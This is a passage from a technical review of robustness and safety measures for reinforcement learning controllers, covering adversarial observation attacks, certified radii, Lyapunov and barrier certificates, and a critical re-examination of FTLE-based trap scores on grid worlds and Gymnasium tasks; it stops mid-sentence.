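Suppose the position sensor on the lava floor can be off by at most one cell. When an agent on the short route is above the last lava cell, a reading one cell too far to the right makes it turn down early, into the pool. On the wide route, the same error puts the agent in the empty row, and a second error on the next step takes it into the lava. The agent on the wide route can therefore recover if the sensor is wrong only once per run, but neither route tolerates a one-cell error if the sensor can be wrong on every step. A margin for observation errors must include a limit on how often they occur as well as on how large they are.

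On a small grid, a program can find the exact worst case. In each cell, the attacker can trigger only the actions that the policy would take in some cell within range, so choosing the worst sequence is an ordinary planning problem. A robot's sensors allow too many false readings for an exact search, so attackers rely on approximations.

Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, attack a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah. Its policy comes with a *critic*, a network $q$ that estimates the return from a state and an action. The attacker works out which small change in the observation $x$ would lead to the action with the lowest estimate, and shifts the observation by a distance $\eta$ in that direction:

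$$x' = x - \eta\, \frac{\nabla_x\, q(\bar x, \pi(x))}{\lVert \nabla_x\, q(\bar x, \pi(x)) \rVert}.$$

The bar means the critic's state input stays fixed, so only the change in action counts. HalfCheetah has 17 sensor readings, and $\eta$ is the length of the error vector across all of them. An error of 0.3 could fall entirely on a single joint or be spread evenly, at about 0.07 per reading.

This attack takes one step in the direction that looks worst locally. It depends on the critic's estimates, and it can miss a more harmful error elsewhere within the same distance or one that is harmful only when combined with a later error. A policy that survives it may still lose to a stronger attacker, as the defended Go programs did.

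### Training against attacks of adjustable strength

Agents can also be trained on attacks, but it is hard to choose how strong the attacks should be. Schott and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to cross a narrow bridge. In open country it can recover from almost any false reading, but on the bridge the same error makes crossing impossible, and the agent learns nothing from it. If the attacks are weak enough for the bridge, the agent learns little from them anywhere else.

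Their solution is to adjust the strength to the situation. For a state $s$ and action $a$, let $Q(s,a)$ be the best achievable return without an attack and $Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a)$ the best achievable return under the worst allowed attack. An attack is *$\alpha$-reward-preserving* if a policy adapted to it can still obtain

$$Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl(Q(s,a) - Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a)\bigr).$$

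If the two returns are 100 and 20 and $\alpha = 0.6$, a return of at least 68 must remain achievable. Nobody knows these ideal returns for a robot, so the program instead estimates what a slightly older copy of the policy would earn. It finds the largest of 40 candidate disturbance strengths that preserves enough reward, then draws the actual strength at random, mostly below that limit.

$\alpha$ also determines how much return the agent will give up for safety. The agent switches to a safer option roughly when the gain in the worst case exceeds $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ times the loss in ordinary conditions. On the lava floor, the wide route scores 2 points less in ordinary conditions, so with $\alpha = 0.6$ the agent would take it if it were more than 3 points better in the worst case. In a small grid world with attacks on the agent's movements, an agent that planned against the full worst case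 was so cautious that it avoided the path to the goal, but with $\alpha = 0.3$ it went to the goal.

On HalfCheetah, Schott and colleagues retrained an existing policy for up to 30 million steps and then attacked it at a range of strengths. Values of $\alpha$ between 0.3 and 0.7 worked well, and 0.6 worked best. The policy with $\alpha = 0.6$ earned more than policies trained at random strengths, both with and without attacks. Each setting had three training runs, and the tests used the same kind of attack as the training.

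An attacker that holds back in this way gives a poor measure of a policy's tolerance. A failure still sets an upper limit on that tolerance, but survival shows only that the policy can withstand an attacker that was trying to leave it a chance to succeed.

Training against attacks can also leave weaknesses that a test at one strength would miss. Policies trained at a constant attack strength did well at that strength but much worse against considerably weaker or stronger attacks. In *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (2023), Ezgi Korkmaz reported that ordinary changes to the image, such as different brightness or a slight rotation, could harm policies with robust training more than policies with standard training. A high score against worst-case errors of one type is therefore weak evidence of tolerance to another type.

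### Certified radii

A certificate must cover every error within the allowed distance at once. One method passes a whole range of observations through the network instead of a single one. Suppose a policy reads one number $x$ and brakes whenever the following quantity is positive:

$$g(x) = \max(0,\, x - 0.5) + \max(0,\, 2 - x) - 1.2.$$

At a true reading of 1, $g$ is 0.3 and the policy brakes. If the reading $x$ can be off by up to 0.1, it lies between 0.9 and 1.1. The first term is then at least 0.4 and the second at least 0.9, so $g$ is at least 0.1 and the policy still brakes. As the allowed error grows, this lower bound on $g$ falls, reaching zero at an error of 0.15, which is the *certified radius* of the decision.

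In fact, this policy brakes at every possible reading. Between 0.5 and 2, the first term grows as fast as the second shrinks, so $g$ stays at 0.3, and outside that range it is larger. The calculation doesn't show this because it combines the lowest values of the two terms, which occur at different $x$. Such errors build up from layer to layer in a large network. Methods that track how the terms depend on each other give larger radii but take more computation.

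*Randomised smoothing* needs no knowledge of the network's interior. It replaces the policy with a new one, which adds random noise to the observation many times, records which action the original policy would take each time, and chooses the most frequent one. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, the most frequent action has probability at least $p_A$ and every other action at most $p_B$, then no error shorter than

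$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi_{\mathcal N}^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi_{\mathcal N}^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can change the choice. Here $\Phi_{\mathcal N}^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.1$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the radius is 0.128.

The program has to estimate these probabilities by sampling. If all 1,000 noisy copies lead to the same action, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that $p_A$ is at least 0.997, which gives a radius of about 0.27. More noise can enlarge the radius but makes the new policy less precise. The certificate applies to this noisier policy, so the tester needs to test that policy's ordinary return again.

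Both methods certify one decision at a time. In a deterministic environment, if every decision along a run has a radius of at least $\epsilon$, errors up to $\epsilon$ change none of the actions, and the run stays the same. The radius for the run is the smallest radius along it, so one close decision can make the certificate too small to be useful. With smoothing, the chance that at least one estimate is wrong also grows with the number of steps. Smoothing an entire run at once requires a further proof, because an attacker can adapt each error to what has happened so far.

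#### When actions are continuous

When a policy sets a force or a speed, almost any change in its observation changes its action at least slightly. A certificate for such a policy therefore first bounds how much the action can change, then bounds the effect of that change on the motion.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Regions of Attraction Using Rollout-Enhanced Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, use a simulated pendulum whose controller is simple enough to do this by hand. The pendulum is one metre long with a mass of one kilogram. If $\theta$ is its angle from upright and $\omega$ its angular speed, the controller applies a torque of

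$$u = -10.2\,\theta - 0.5\,\omega.$$

A certificate for the controller alone can show that errors of up to 0.01 in both readings change the torque by at most 10.7 × 0.01 = 0.107, but it doesn't bound how far those errors move the pendulum. Near upright, gravity pushes the pendulum over with a torque of about $9.81\,\theta$, and the controller's opposing torque is only $0.39\,\theta$ larger. If the sensor constantly reads 0.01 radians too high, the pendulum comes to rest about 0.22 radians from upright, more than twenty times the sensor's error.

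### Starting states found by sampling

A push or a slip can also leave the system itself in the wrong state. The largest disturbance the policy tolerates is then the distance from the desired equilibrium to the nearest edge of its region of attraction. Beyond that distance, some runs do not return to the equilibrium.

In *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning*, Xu and Tran (2025) estimated such regions by simulation. They trained neural network policies to balance a pendulum on a cart, using two models of the same laboratory equipment. One model included details such as friction, which the other, a simplified linear version, ignored. Both policies learned from starts near the upright position and counted as trained when they could balance the pendulum for 20 seconds in 95 per cent of runs.

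To estimate the region of attraction, Xu and Tran simulated 80,979 starting states for 40 seconds each. A run succeeded if the pendulum was within 0.05 radians of upright throughout the last second and the cart never moved more than 0.2 metres from the middle of its track.

| Policy trained on | Tested on | Successful starts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified model | Simplified model | 26,583 | 33% |
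| Simplified model | Detailed model | 16,318 | 20% |
| Detailed model | Detailed model | 46,178 | 57% |

These percentages depend on how the starts were chosen, so they do not measure what share of the state space the basin covers. An initial uniform sample of 5,000 starts was too sparse, so Xu and Tran gathered more in growing neighbourhoods around those that had already succeeded. Comparing the three rows is more informative because they all used the same starts. The search also concentrated on the outer edge of the region and left a gap with few samples near the upright position. Xu and Tran assume that starts in the gap are stable because stable ones surround them, which is plausible but unproven.

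The policy from the simplified model performed worse on the detailed model than on the simplified one, and worse still on the real equipment. In five trials on the equipment, the pendulum fell once and the cart ran off the track twice. In the other two, the pendulum stayed up for over 40 seconds, but the cart shook constantly. Even a perfect proof about the simplified model would not have prevented these failures. The policy from the detailed model balanced the pendulum and recovered from taps of up to about 14 degrees. A sensitivity analysis pointed to friction on the cart as one likely cause of the difference.

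### Proving a region with a Lyapunov function

A proof needs a way to cover endless runs from infinitely many starts. A *Lyapunov function* provides one. It assigns each state a number $V(s)$, much like the energy of a ball that rolls to the bottom of a bowl while friction slows it down. It must meet three conditions:

- $V$ is zero at the goal state.
- $V$ is positive at every other state in the region.
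- $V$ falls along every run, so that $V(f(s)) < V(s)$ at each step or, for continuous motion, its rate of change is negative.

Suppose these conditions hold at every state where $V$ is at most some number $\rho$, and that those states form a closed and bounded region. A run that starts in this region can never leave, because leaving would require $V$ to rise. If $V$ and the motion are continuous, the run must also approach the goal. The whole region therefore belongs to the region of attraction, and we can establish this without simulating any runs.

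The size of the proved region depends on the choice of $V$. Wang and colleagues test their method on a system of ten variables, each of which changes at the rate

$$\dot x_i = -x_i + \delta x_i^2,$$

where a disturbance $\delta$ can take any value from −1 to 1. If a variable starts above 1 and $\delta$ stays at 1, the variable grows without limit. If every variable starts between −1 and 1, all ten shrink to zero whatever the disturbance does. The interior of this ten-dimensional cube is the *robust region of attraction*, the set of states that return under every allowed disturbance.

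A natural candidate is $V = x_1^2 + \dots + x_{10}^2$. Its rate of change is

$$\dot V = -2 \sum_i x_i^2 (1 - \delta x_i),$$

which is negative everywhere in the cube except at the goal. The states with equal $V$ form spheres, however, and the largest sphere that fits in the cube has radius 1. With two variables, the corresponding circle covers 79 per cent of the square. With ten, the sphere covers only 0.25 per cent of the cube, so a correct proof would leave out nearly all the safe states.

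#### Learning a better function

A function known from the work of the mathematician Vladimir Zubov can identify the whole region of attraction. Its value $V$ at a state is the squared distance from the goal, added up over an endless run from that state. For suitably stable systems, this total is finite only if the run settles at the goal, so the region of attraction is the set of all states with a finite total. With disturbances, $V$ is the largest total that any allowed disturbance can produce. Wang and colleagues convert $V$ to $v = 1 - e^{-\alpha V}$, where $\alpha$ is a positive constant, so that $v$ runs from 0 at the goal to 1 outside the region. They then train a neural network to satisfy the differential equation for $v$.

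A network can satisfy this equation almost everywhere and still be useless. In one test, it gave the value 1 nearly everywhere except close to the goal, which suggests that hardly any state is safe. The training error was low because a constant function equal to 1 satisfies the equation. Adding estimates from simulated runs solved the problem. The learned regions for the pendulum and another two-variable system then agreed with those from a standard grid calculation, and a slice through the ten-variable region came close to the true one. This agreement is good evidence that the learned regions are accurate, but it doesn't prove that they are accurate between the points compared.

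Malik, Tariq and Akhtar (2026), in *Learning Regions of Attraction for Transverse Feedback Linearization under Controller Singularities*, distinguish the part of a region of attraction that they verified from the part that they only tested. They studied a wheeled robot following a circle or a wavy line, and a quadrotor flying in a vertical plane. Engineers derive these controllers from the equations of motion instead of training them. The formulas break down in some states, such as when the wheeled robot stands still, so the region must exclude every starting state that leads to one of them.

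The inner layer of each estimate uses a known quadratic function. A program divides the states into boxes, computes bounds that hold throughout each box, and splits any box it can't decide. The outer layer comes from a neural network, and the researchers test it on random samples. The last two columns of the table give the share of the simulated region each estimate covers.

| System | Simulated region, as share of all states considered | Verified inner layer | Whole estimate |
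|---|---|---|---|
| Robot on a circle | 84.8% | 6.4% | 72.0% |
| Robot on a wavy line | 95.0% | 1.1% | 83.4% |
| Quadrotor | 56.2% | 0.0% | 19.1% |

The full estimates for the robot look impressive, but almost all of that coverage is in the tested layer. Malik and colleagues call even the inner layer verified rather than proved, because the check relies on the accuracy of a mathematical software library.

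They give a statistical limit for the outer layer. For each system, they combined the estimates from four training runs, simulated a million random starts, and found one unsafe start inside the combined estimate. With 99.9999 per cent confidence, and apart from simulation errors, unsafe states inside that estimate make up at most 0.0017 per cent of all the states considered. This is ample for a robot that starts at random, but less reassuring against an opponent who can choose the start, since the opponent needs only one unsafe state.

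### A candidate that passed without being valid

*Lyapunov Stability Learning with Nonlinear Control via Inductive Biases* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) examines why automatic methods sometimes accept a bad Lyapunov function. In these methods, one program trains a network to act as $V$, and another, the verifier, looks for states that break the conditions. Close to the goal, both $V$ and its rate of change approach zero, so tiny numerical errors can look like violations. Several methods therefore have the verifier skip a small ball around the goal. In Lu and colleagues' tests, the ball's radius was 0.2 for a pendulum and 0.1 for a vehicle that follows a path.

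Even a valid check that skips the ball can prove only that runs reach it. Lu and colleagues also found a candidate that passed verification but was not a Lyapunov function. Training had produced a function that exploited the gap in the check, much as a policy exploits a faulty reward.

A one-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Suppose that each step multiplies the distance from the goal by 1.1, so every run moves away. Let $V$ be $1/|s|$ at distances of 0.1 or more, and $1000\,s^2$ closer in. $V$ is zero at the goal. Outside the ball of radius 0.1, $V$ is positive and falls at every step because the runs are moving away from the goal. All the violations lie inside the ball, where $V$ rises from 0 to 10 and which the verifier does not check. A further check would rule out this candidate, since no region of low $V$ surrounds the ball.

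Lu and colleagues built their network so that $V$ is zero at the goal and, they argue, positive elsewhere, which leaves only the third condition to check. They do not exclude a ball around the goal, but they check the condition on a dense grid, with points 0.002 apart for the pendulum. A grid proves the condition only with a bound on how much the rate of change of $V$ can vary between neighbouring points. The proof can then require $V$ to fall at some minimum rate at each grid point, but no fixed minimum works right next to the goal, where the rate must approach zero, so that area needs a separate argument.

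Exact checks are also slow. In the pendulum tests without an extra term to enlarge the region, a method with an exact solver took about 92 minutes per successful case, while the grid-based method took about 3 minutes. Both times include training, and the pendulum has only two variables.

### Proofs of never entering unsafe states

Sometimes it is enough to show that a policy avoids unsafe states, even if it never reaches the goal. A *barrier function* $B$ is positive in every unsafe state and at most zero in every starting state. If the next state $f(s)$ satisfies $B(f(s)) \le 0$ whenever $B(s) \le 0$, no run can reach an unsafe state.

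The lava-floor policy that gets stuck in the bottom row has a simple barrier function, with $B = -1$ on the 22 free cells and $B = 1$ on the lava. From every free cell the policy moves to another free cell, so it never enters the lava. The proof holds even though the policy never reaches the goal from five of those cells, so a Lyapunov function for the goal could not cover them.

*Reachability analysis* instead follows a whole set of states forward. A program starts with a box containing every possible starting state, then computes a box containing every state reachable one step later, and repeats this for each further step. If no box contains an unsafe state, no run reaches one within that time. To avoid missing any states, the boxes must err on the large side, and the excess accumulates. If each step makes the box 10 per cent wider than necessary, it is about 7 times too wide after 20 steps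 and nearly 14,000 times too wide after 100. The analysis may then report a possible collision that could not happen in any real run.

To account for disturbances up to a given size, both methods must consider every such disturbance at every step. A policy that passes is certified to tolerate disturbances up to that size.

### A certificate from the separation rate

Nasir and Zenati derive a certificate from the finite-time Lyapunov exponent (FTLE), the average exponential rate at which the fastest-separating neighbours of a state move apart. Take a convex region, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points, and let $\sigma_{\max}$ be the highest FTLE in it over $N$ steps. The flow map stretches each short piece of the line between two starts by a factor of at most $e^{\sigma_{\max} N}$, so it cannot stretch the whole line by more:

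$$\lVert \Phi(s_b) - \Phi(s_a) \rVert \le e^{\sigma_{\max} N}\, \lVert s_b - s_a \rVert.$$

To keep the two runs within $\epsilon$ of each other after $N$ steps, it is enough that the starting error $\delta$ satisfies

$$\delta < \epsilon\, e^{-\sigma_{\max} N}.$$

They apply this to a trained policy that swings a pendulum up and balances it. The region is a circle of radius 1.60 around the upright position in the plane of angle and angular speed. They report a highest FTLE of 0.7158 over 20 steps. The exponent is therefore 0.7158 × 20 = 14.316, and errors could grow by a factor of about 1.65 million. With a final tolerance of 0.05, the certified starting error is

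$$\frac{0.05}{1.65 \times 10^6} \approx 3.0 \times 10^{-8}.$$

An angle of this size moves the tip of a one-metre pendulum by 30 nanometres. Single-precision numbers, which neural networks commonly use, are about $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$ apart just above 1. The certified error is a quarter of that gap, so adding it to an angle of 1 radian would not change the stored number. Nasir and Zenati acknowledge that the certified error is small but regard the result as a concrete guarantee. Any real sensor error or push would be larger than the certified error.

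The bound is loose because it applies the fastest rate of separation in the region to every pair of starting states and assumes that the error points in the worst direction. The exponential magnifies any overestimate of that rate, as the table shows for 20 steps and a tolerance of 0.05.

| Highest FTLE in the region | Growth over 20 steps | Certified starting error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7158 | 1,650,000 | 0.00000003 |
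| 0.3 | 403 | 0.00012 |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 0.0068 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.05 |
| −0.1 | 0.14 | 0.37 |

When a policy pulls all nearby runs together, the FTLE is negative and the certificate becomes useful. A policy that balances well should do this near the upright position, and Nasir and Zenati describe the FTLE over the pendulum's states as low and flat. Growth by a factor of 1.65 million in 20 steps doesn't fit that description.

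Error growth of 1.65 million times over 20 steps also doesn't fit the paper's stated method, which compares neighbouring points on a grid. In the standard version of this task, 20 steps last one second and the angular speed cannot exceed 8 in either direction, so two runs that start side by side can end at most about 23 units apart, counting angle and speed together. To grow that much, the gap between them must have started at no more than 0.000014, and a grid that fine would need over 40 billion points to cover the circle. The paper may have mixed up its units. If 0.7158 were a rate per second, errors would only about double over the 20 steps, and the certified starting error would be 0.024. The paper doesn't describe the calculation in enough detail to tell whether this is what happened.

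#### What the bound takes for granted

The argument holds only if the flow map has a derivative at every point between the two starts, which is not the case when a policy switches abruptly. Suppose a robot goes to −1 if it starts to the left of a line and to +1 if it starts to the right. On a grid with points 0.1 apart, the two neighbours on either side of the line end 2 units apart, so the growth factor appears to be 20. The formula would then certify a starting error of 0.0025 for a tolerance of 0.05, but two starts only 0.001 apart, one on each side of the line, still end 2 units apart. Policies that choose from a list of actions often switch in this way, and the certificate does not apply where they do. Sharp corners without jumps, as in many neural networks, are less of a problem because one can use the steepest slope on either side.

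Even when the flow map is smooth, the highest FTLE on a grid may miss a higher value on a narrow ridge between grid points. If the sampled maximum is wrong, it is too low, which makes the certified error too large. A valid certificate must rule this out, so it needs an upper bound on the FTLE throughout each grid cell, for instance from the same kind of range calculation that gives certified radii.

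The bound also covers only a single error at the start and only the positions after 20 steps. It does not show whether the pendulum ends up balanced, since two runs can stay close together while both fall.

A tester could look for an upper limit on the tolerated error by starting pairs of runs farther and farther apart and recording the smallest starting distance at which two runs end more than 0.05 apart. Nasir and Zenati don't report such a test. If that distance were 0.1, the tolerated error would lie between $3.0 \times 10^{-8}$ and 0.1, a range of more than six orders of magnitude, and the certificate would have done almost nothing to narrow it.

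## Testing the measures on grid worlds and continuous control

A safety score is useful if it predicts failures found by other means. Suppose a tester calculates a score for twenty policies and then counts how often each fails in ordinary runs. If the policies with the worst scores also fail most often, the score has passed a first test. The score must also pass this test on policies that weren't used to design it, because anyone can adjust a threshold until the score fits the policies they already have.

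Grushin and colleagues checked their safety margins in this way on held-out Atari data, and Dash compared local goal support with the exact basins of 7,760 maps. The evidence for Mean Boundary Repulsion (MBR), Aggregated Spurious Attractor Strength (ASAS) and its time-aware version (TASAS) comes from Nasir and Zenati's own 2025 paper, in which they calculated the scores for agents on three grid worlds and for three ready-made policies on continuous control tasks.

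No independent replication or published criticism of these experiments seems to have appeared by October 2026. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) compares more than a dozen methods in a table, and none of them uses the finite-time Lyapunov exponent (FTLE) or counts attractors. The survey is about proofs and probability bounds, so the omission is not a judgement on the scores, but it does suggest that few people have adopted them.

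### Three grid worlds

Nasir and Zenati trained a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the future return of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. They used the same training settings on all three floors and switched off random exploration before measuring. One floor has a single wall, the second has scattered blocks, and the third has a U-shaped obstacle that traps an agent heading straight for the goal.

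A high MBR is supposed to indicate safety, while a high ASAS or TASAS indicates traps. An episode is one attempt at the task during training, so the rows for episode 0 describe untrained networks.

| Floor | Episode | MBR | ASAS | TASAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 0 | 0.0040 | 21.1217 | 21.0317 |
| Wall | 50 | 0.1029 | 0.4961 | 0.0577 |
| Wall | 150 | 0.0901 | 0.7437 | 0.1519 |
| Wall | 750 | 0.1058 | 0.7496 | 0.2028 |
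| Wall | 1,200 | 0.0994 | 0.4427 | 0.0544 |
| Blocks | 0 | 0.0845 | 515.8000 | 515.8000 |
| Blocks | 150 | 0.0900 | 0.8182 | 0.0501 |
| Blocks | 750 | 0.1100 | 0.7674 | 0.2244 |
| Blocks | 1,200 | 0.0807 | 0.8311 | 0.0550 |
| U-shape | 0 | 0.0101 | 82.5876 | 82.5876 |
| U-shape | 150 | 0.0955 | 1.2938 | 1.2938 |
| U-shape | 750 | 0.0911 | 1.9835 | 1.9835 |
| U-shape | 1,200 | 0.0911 | 1.2258 | 0.0727 |

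ASAS and TASAS pass the easiest test, since both are far higher for the untrained networks than for any trained one. The exact values at episode 0 mean little, because so few runs reach the goal. For example, a score of 515.8 could come from 2,579 runs in the spurious peaks and 5 in the goal's busiest cell. One more run in that cell would lower the score to about 430.

Telling trained policies apart is harder and more useful. On the floor with the wall, all three scores at episode 50 are close to those at episode 1,200, but TASAS more than triples in between. The policy may have got worse and then recovered, or the score may fluctuate for reasons unrelated to safety. A success rate for each row would help settle this, but Nasir and Zenati report no returns, success rates or crash rates. They also give no random seeds or confidence intervals, so readers can't tell how much the scores would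 change if they retrained the agent.

#### MBR does not separate trained from untrained

On the floor with scattered blocks, the untrained network has an MBR of 0.0845 and the fully trained one has 0.0807. Nasir and Zenati describe values from 0.08 to 0.11 on this floor as healthy, a range that includes the untrained network. The untrained network may score this high because its policy sends runs from neighbouring cells into different loops. The runs then end far apart, which raises the FTLE beside the blocks even though hardly any of them reach the goal.

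Choosing the best trained policy by MBR also gives a different result from choosing it by TASAS. On both the wall and the blocks floors, the policy at episode 750 has the highest MBR of any trained version but also the highest TASAS, so choosing by MBR would select the policy with the worst traps. Across the ten trained rows, the rank correlation between the two scores is about 0.38, whereas it would be negative if policies with stronger barriers also had weaker traps. Ten rows from what may be only three training runs are too few to establish a relationship. The two scores also measure different failures, so MBR could be accurate for obstacles and TASAS for traps. Crash counts would show whether MBR is accurate for obstacles.

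In the U-shaped trap, MBR is 0.0911 at both episode 750 and episode 1,200, while TASAS falls by 96 per cent. The policy change that removed those traps did not alter the MBR.

#### What TASAS adds to ASAS

The same two rows are the best evidence for a time-aware score. At episode 750, ASAS and TASAS are both 1.98, so none of the large peaks outside the goal allowed an escape. At episode 1,200, ASAS is still above 1, the level Nasir and Zenati treat as critical, so a tester using only ASAS would have rejected both policies for the same reason. But TASAS is only 0.07, because about 94 per cent of the weight in the peaks is now at places from which a restarted run reaches the goal.

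A longer time limit would have let the runs in those harmless peaks arrive, and it would probably have lowered ASAS too. The result therefore supports the distinction between traps and slow routes more than it supports this formula.

Small values of TASAS are hard to interpret. Nasir and Zenati conclude that the trained policy is "free of persistent traps" on the wall floor, where TASAS is 0.0544. They conclude that it has a minor but persistent trap on the blocks floor, where TASAS is 0.0550, partly because a faint attractor is visible in the plot. They describe the peaks in the U-shape as temporary waypoints based on its TASAS of 0.0727, the highest of the three values.

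In a deterministic grid world, every restart from the same cell takes the same path, so each peak counts in full or not at all. Every peak in the sum also has at least $\alpha$ times the count of the goal's busiest cell, where $\alpha$ is the threshold the tester chose. The smallest value in the table is 0.0501, so $\alpha$ was at most about 0.05. If it was 0.05, each of the five values below 0.1 comes from a single trap, because two traps would add up to at least 0.1. Raising $\alpha$ to 0.06 would then have reduced four of those five scores to zero.

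The scores also limit how many runs can have ended in the counted traps. The total number of runs is at least the count in the goal's busiest cell plus the counts in all the peaks. The share of runs in the persistent peaks is therefore at most

$$\frac{\text{TASAS}}{1 + \text{ASAS}},$$

which is 3.8 per cent for the fully trained policy on the wall floor and 3.0 per cent on the blocks floor. An operator who can accept one failure in 1,000 runs would not regard either policy as free of traps on this evidence. The limit also leaves out traps below the threshold and any cells of a loop that are not local peaks.

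### Mountain car, pendulum and lunar lander

For the continuous tasks, Nasir and Zenati downloaded policies trained by others. All three tasks come from Gymnasium, a widely used collection of simulated environments. The paper reports ASAS and TASAS for each policy, but not MBR.

| Task | Training algorithm | State variables | Variables shown | ASAS | TASAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | TQC | 2 | 2 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
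| Pendulum | SAC | 2 | 2 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
| Lunar lander | TD3 | 8 | 2 | 3.9038 | 3.9038 |

The mountain car is too weak to drive straight up a hill, so the policy must rock it back and forth in the valley to build up speed. The FTLE map shows this motion as a spiral, with bright bands at the valley walls. In the histogram of final states, the runs form one path to the goal. The pendulum policy swings the pendulum upright and holds it there, and its histogram has one compact peak at the goal. The plots for both policies are consistent with their scores of zero.

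A score of zero can miss many small traps, as an earlier example showed, so these two results would be more convincing if success rates were reported with them. Both policies also appear to be good, and a tester would have to include a bad pendulum policy to show that the score can detect one.

#### The lunar lander

The third policy steers a spacecraft to a landing pad. The state consists of the lander's two coordinates, two velocities, angle and rate of turn, and whether each of the two legs is touching the ground. Nasir and Zenati varied only the coordinates and set the other six variables to zero, so every run began with the lander upright and motionless at some point above or beside the pad.

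Some runs reached the pad, but the histogram also showed two bright arms that led elsewhere. ASAS and TASAS were equal, so no run restarted from a large peak outside the pad reached it. Nasir and Zenati concluded that the policy was "demonstrably unsafe" and that this would have been hard to discover without their method.

The score does not support such a strong conclusion, because it doesn't separate crashes from other endings. *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics based on Simulations* (2022) counts three kinds of failure on this task: running out of time, touching the ground incorrectly and flying off the screen. All three can produce a peak outside the goal, but so can a gentle landing next to the pad. A lander resting there will probably never "escape" to the pad, so TASAS would count it as a persistent trap.

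ASAS also compares the sum of all the outside peaks with only the busiest cell of the goal. If every run ended either in the goal or in a counted peak, a score of 3.9038 means that 20 per cent of runs reached the goal if it is one cell, but 72 per cent if it covers ten cells and the landings are spread evenly over them. Nasir and Zenati don't report how many cells make up the goal.

By contrast, *DreamLander* (2026) counts the crashes of a policy that lands a spacecraft in a different simulator. In 100 runs with random starts like those in training, the policy landed 92 times and crashed 8 times. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the crash rate is wide, at roughly 4 to 15 per cent, but an operator can interpret it.

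*DreamLander* also shows how a histogram of positions could make a policy look safer than it is. Every run in its evaluation headed for the landing zone, including the 8 that crashed. If those landers came down in the zone but too fast or at a bad angle, their final positions would count as arrivals at the goal.

Another difficulty is that the policy may seldom or never meet the starting states in normal use. A falling lander that is far to one side of the pad will normally have some speed, and probably some tilt. A policy can learn to handle those states without learning what to do when the lander is motionless in the same place. Failures from such starting states matter if the lander could get into them, for instance after an engine fault, but they do not show how often the policy fails in normal use.

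The lander task also has more variables than the other two, uses a different algorithm, has a different goal, and is the only one in which the state is only partially observed. Its high score may reflect a bad policy, a misleading choice of starting states, or both.

#### What return did the policy earn?

Nasir and Zenati present their method as a way to find flaws in policies that look successful by reward alone. To support this claim for the lander, they would need to show that the policy earned a high return, but they report neither its return nor the name of the policy they downloaded.

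Pages for public policies often include that information. On Hugging Face, the website Nasir and Zenati used, the page for a TD3 policy on the mountain car task gives a mean return of 93.46 with a standard deviation of 0.05. They used a TQC policy on that task, so the figure does not describe theirs. The user qgallouedec shares a TD3 policy for the exact lander task in *td3-LunarLanderContinuous-v2-3737576869*, with a results file and a video. It could be the policy in the paper, but nothing links the two.

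For the same task, araffin's SAC policy in *SAC Agent playing LunarLanderContinuous-v2* has a mean return of 251.89 and a standard deviation of 71.75. This is a success by the usual standard. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback-modulated TD-STDP* (2020), which uses a version with four discrete actions, counts the task as solved when the average return over 100 runs reaches 200.

Even a published mean and standard deviation leave the failure rate open. For any set of returns with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the share that lies at least $k$ below the mean satisfies

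$$P(G \le m - k) \ \le\ \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + k^2}.$$

For araffin's policy and a return of zero or less, $k$ is 251.89 and the limit is 7.5 per cent. The published figures would be the same if 7.5 per cent of runs scored 0 and the rest scored 272.3, but they are also compatible with no run scoring below 100. A policy that just reaches the standard of 200 could fail much more often. If its good landings score 270 and its crashes score −100, it can crash in 19 per cent of runs and still average 200.

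So the lander policy may well have looked successful while being unsafe, as Nasir and Zenati claim. Showing this would require measuring the return and counting failures from the same starting states, then counting failures again from ordinary starting states. Anyone who repeats the experiment should also record the environment version, because RL Baselines3 Zoo, a collection of training settings and trained agents, has replaced LunarLander-v2 with LunarLander-v3 in its settings.

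### From a grid to eight dimensions

On a small grid, a tester can check a score against the exact share of trapped starts. With continuous variables, the tester has to compare the score with another estimate from sampled runs, which has its own margin of error.

A two-dimensional plot covers the whole state of the mountain car and the pendulum, which have only two variables each, but only a thin slice of the lander's state. Most runs leave that slice on the first step, because gravity gives a motionless lander some downward speed unless the engine balances it exactly. Two starts at the same coordinates but with different speeds may lead to different places, so the slice has no flow map of its own. Its arrows and "highways" are projections of motion through the full state space.

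A cart rolling at constant speed $v$ shows how much a slice can hide. After $N$ steps its position is $x + Nv$. Suppose a tester studies only carts that start at rest. Moving the start by one centimetre moves the end by one centimetre, so the FTLE over the slice is 0. But a small error in the speed grows twentyfold into an error in the position over 20 steps. The full Jacobian is

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 20 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

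which has a largest growth factor of about 20.05 and an FTLE of ln(20.05)/20, or 0.15.

An FTLE computed on a slice, using only some of the rows and columns of the Jacobian, can never exceed the true FTLE at the same starting point, because part of a matrix can't stretch an error more than the whole matrix does. A low value on the slice therefore doesn't show that errors in the missing variables stay small. The full value also depends on the units, because changing speed from metres per second to kilometres per hour changes the numbers in the matrix. The tester should scale each variable by the size of error expected in it and report the scales.

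Restarts cause a further problem for TASAS. A peak in the lander's histogram has two coordinates, but a new run needs values for all eight variables, and the published procedure does not specify how to fill in the other six. If the program sets them to zero, it starts a different run, with the lander at rest, instead of continuing the one that ended at the peak. To check whether a run can escape, the program must store the run's complete final state and continue from it.

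Using a full grid instead of a slice soon becomes impractical. With 50 intervals for each of the lander's six continuous variables and two possible values for each leg, there are

$$50^6 \times 2^2 = 62.5 \text{ billion}$$

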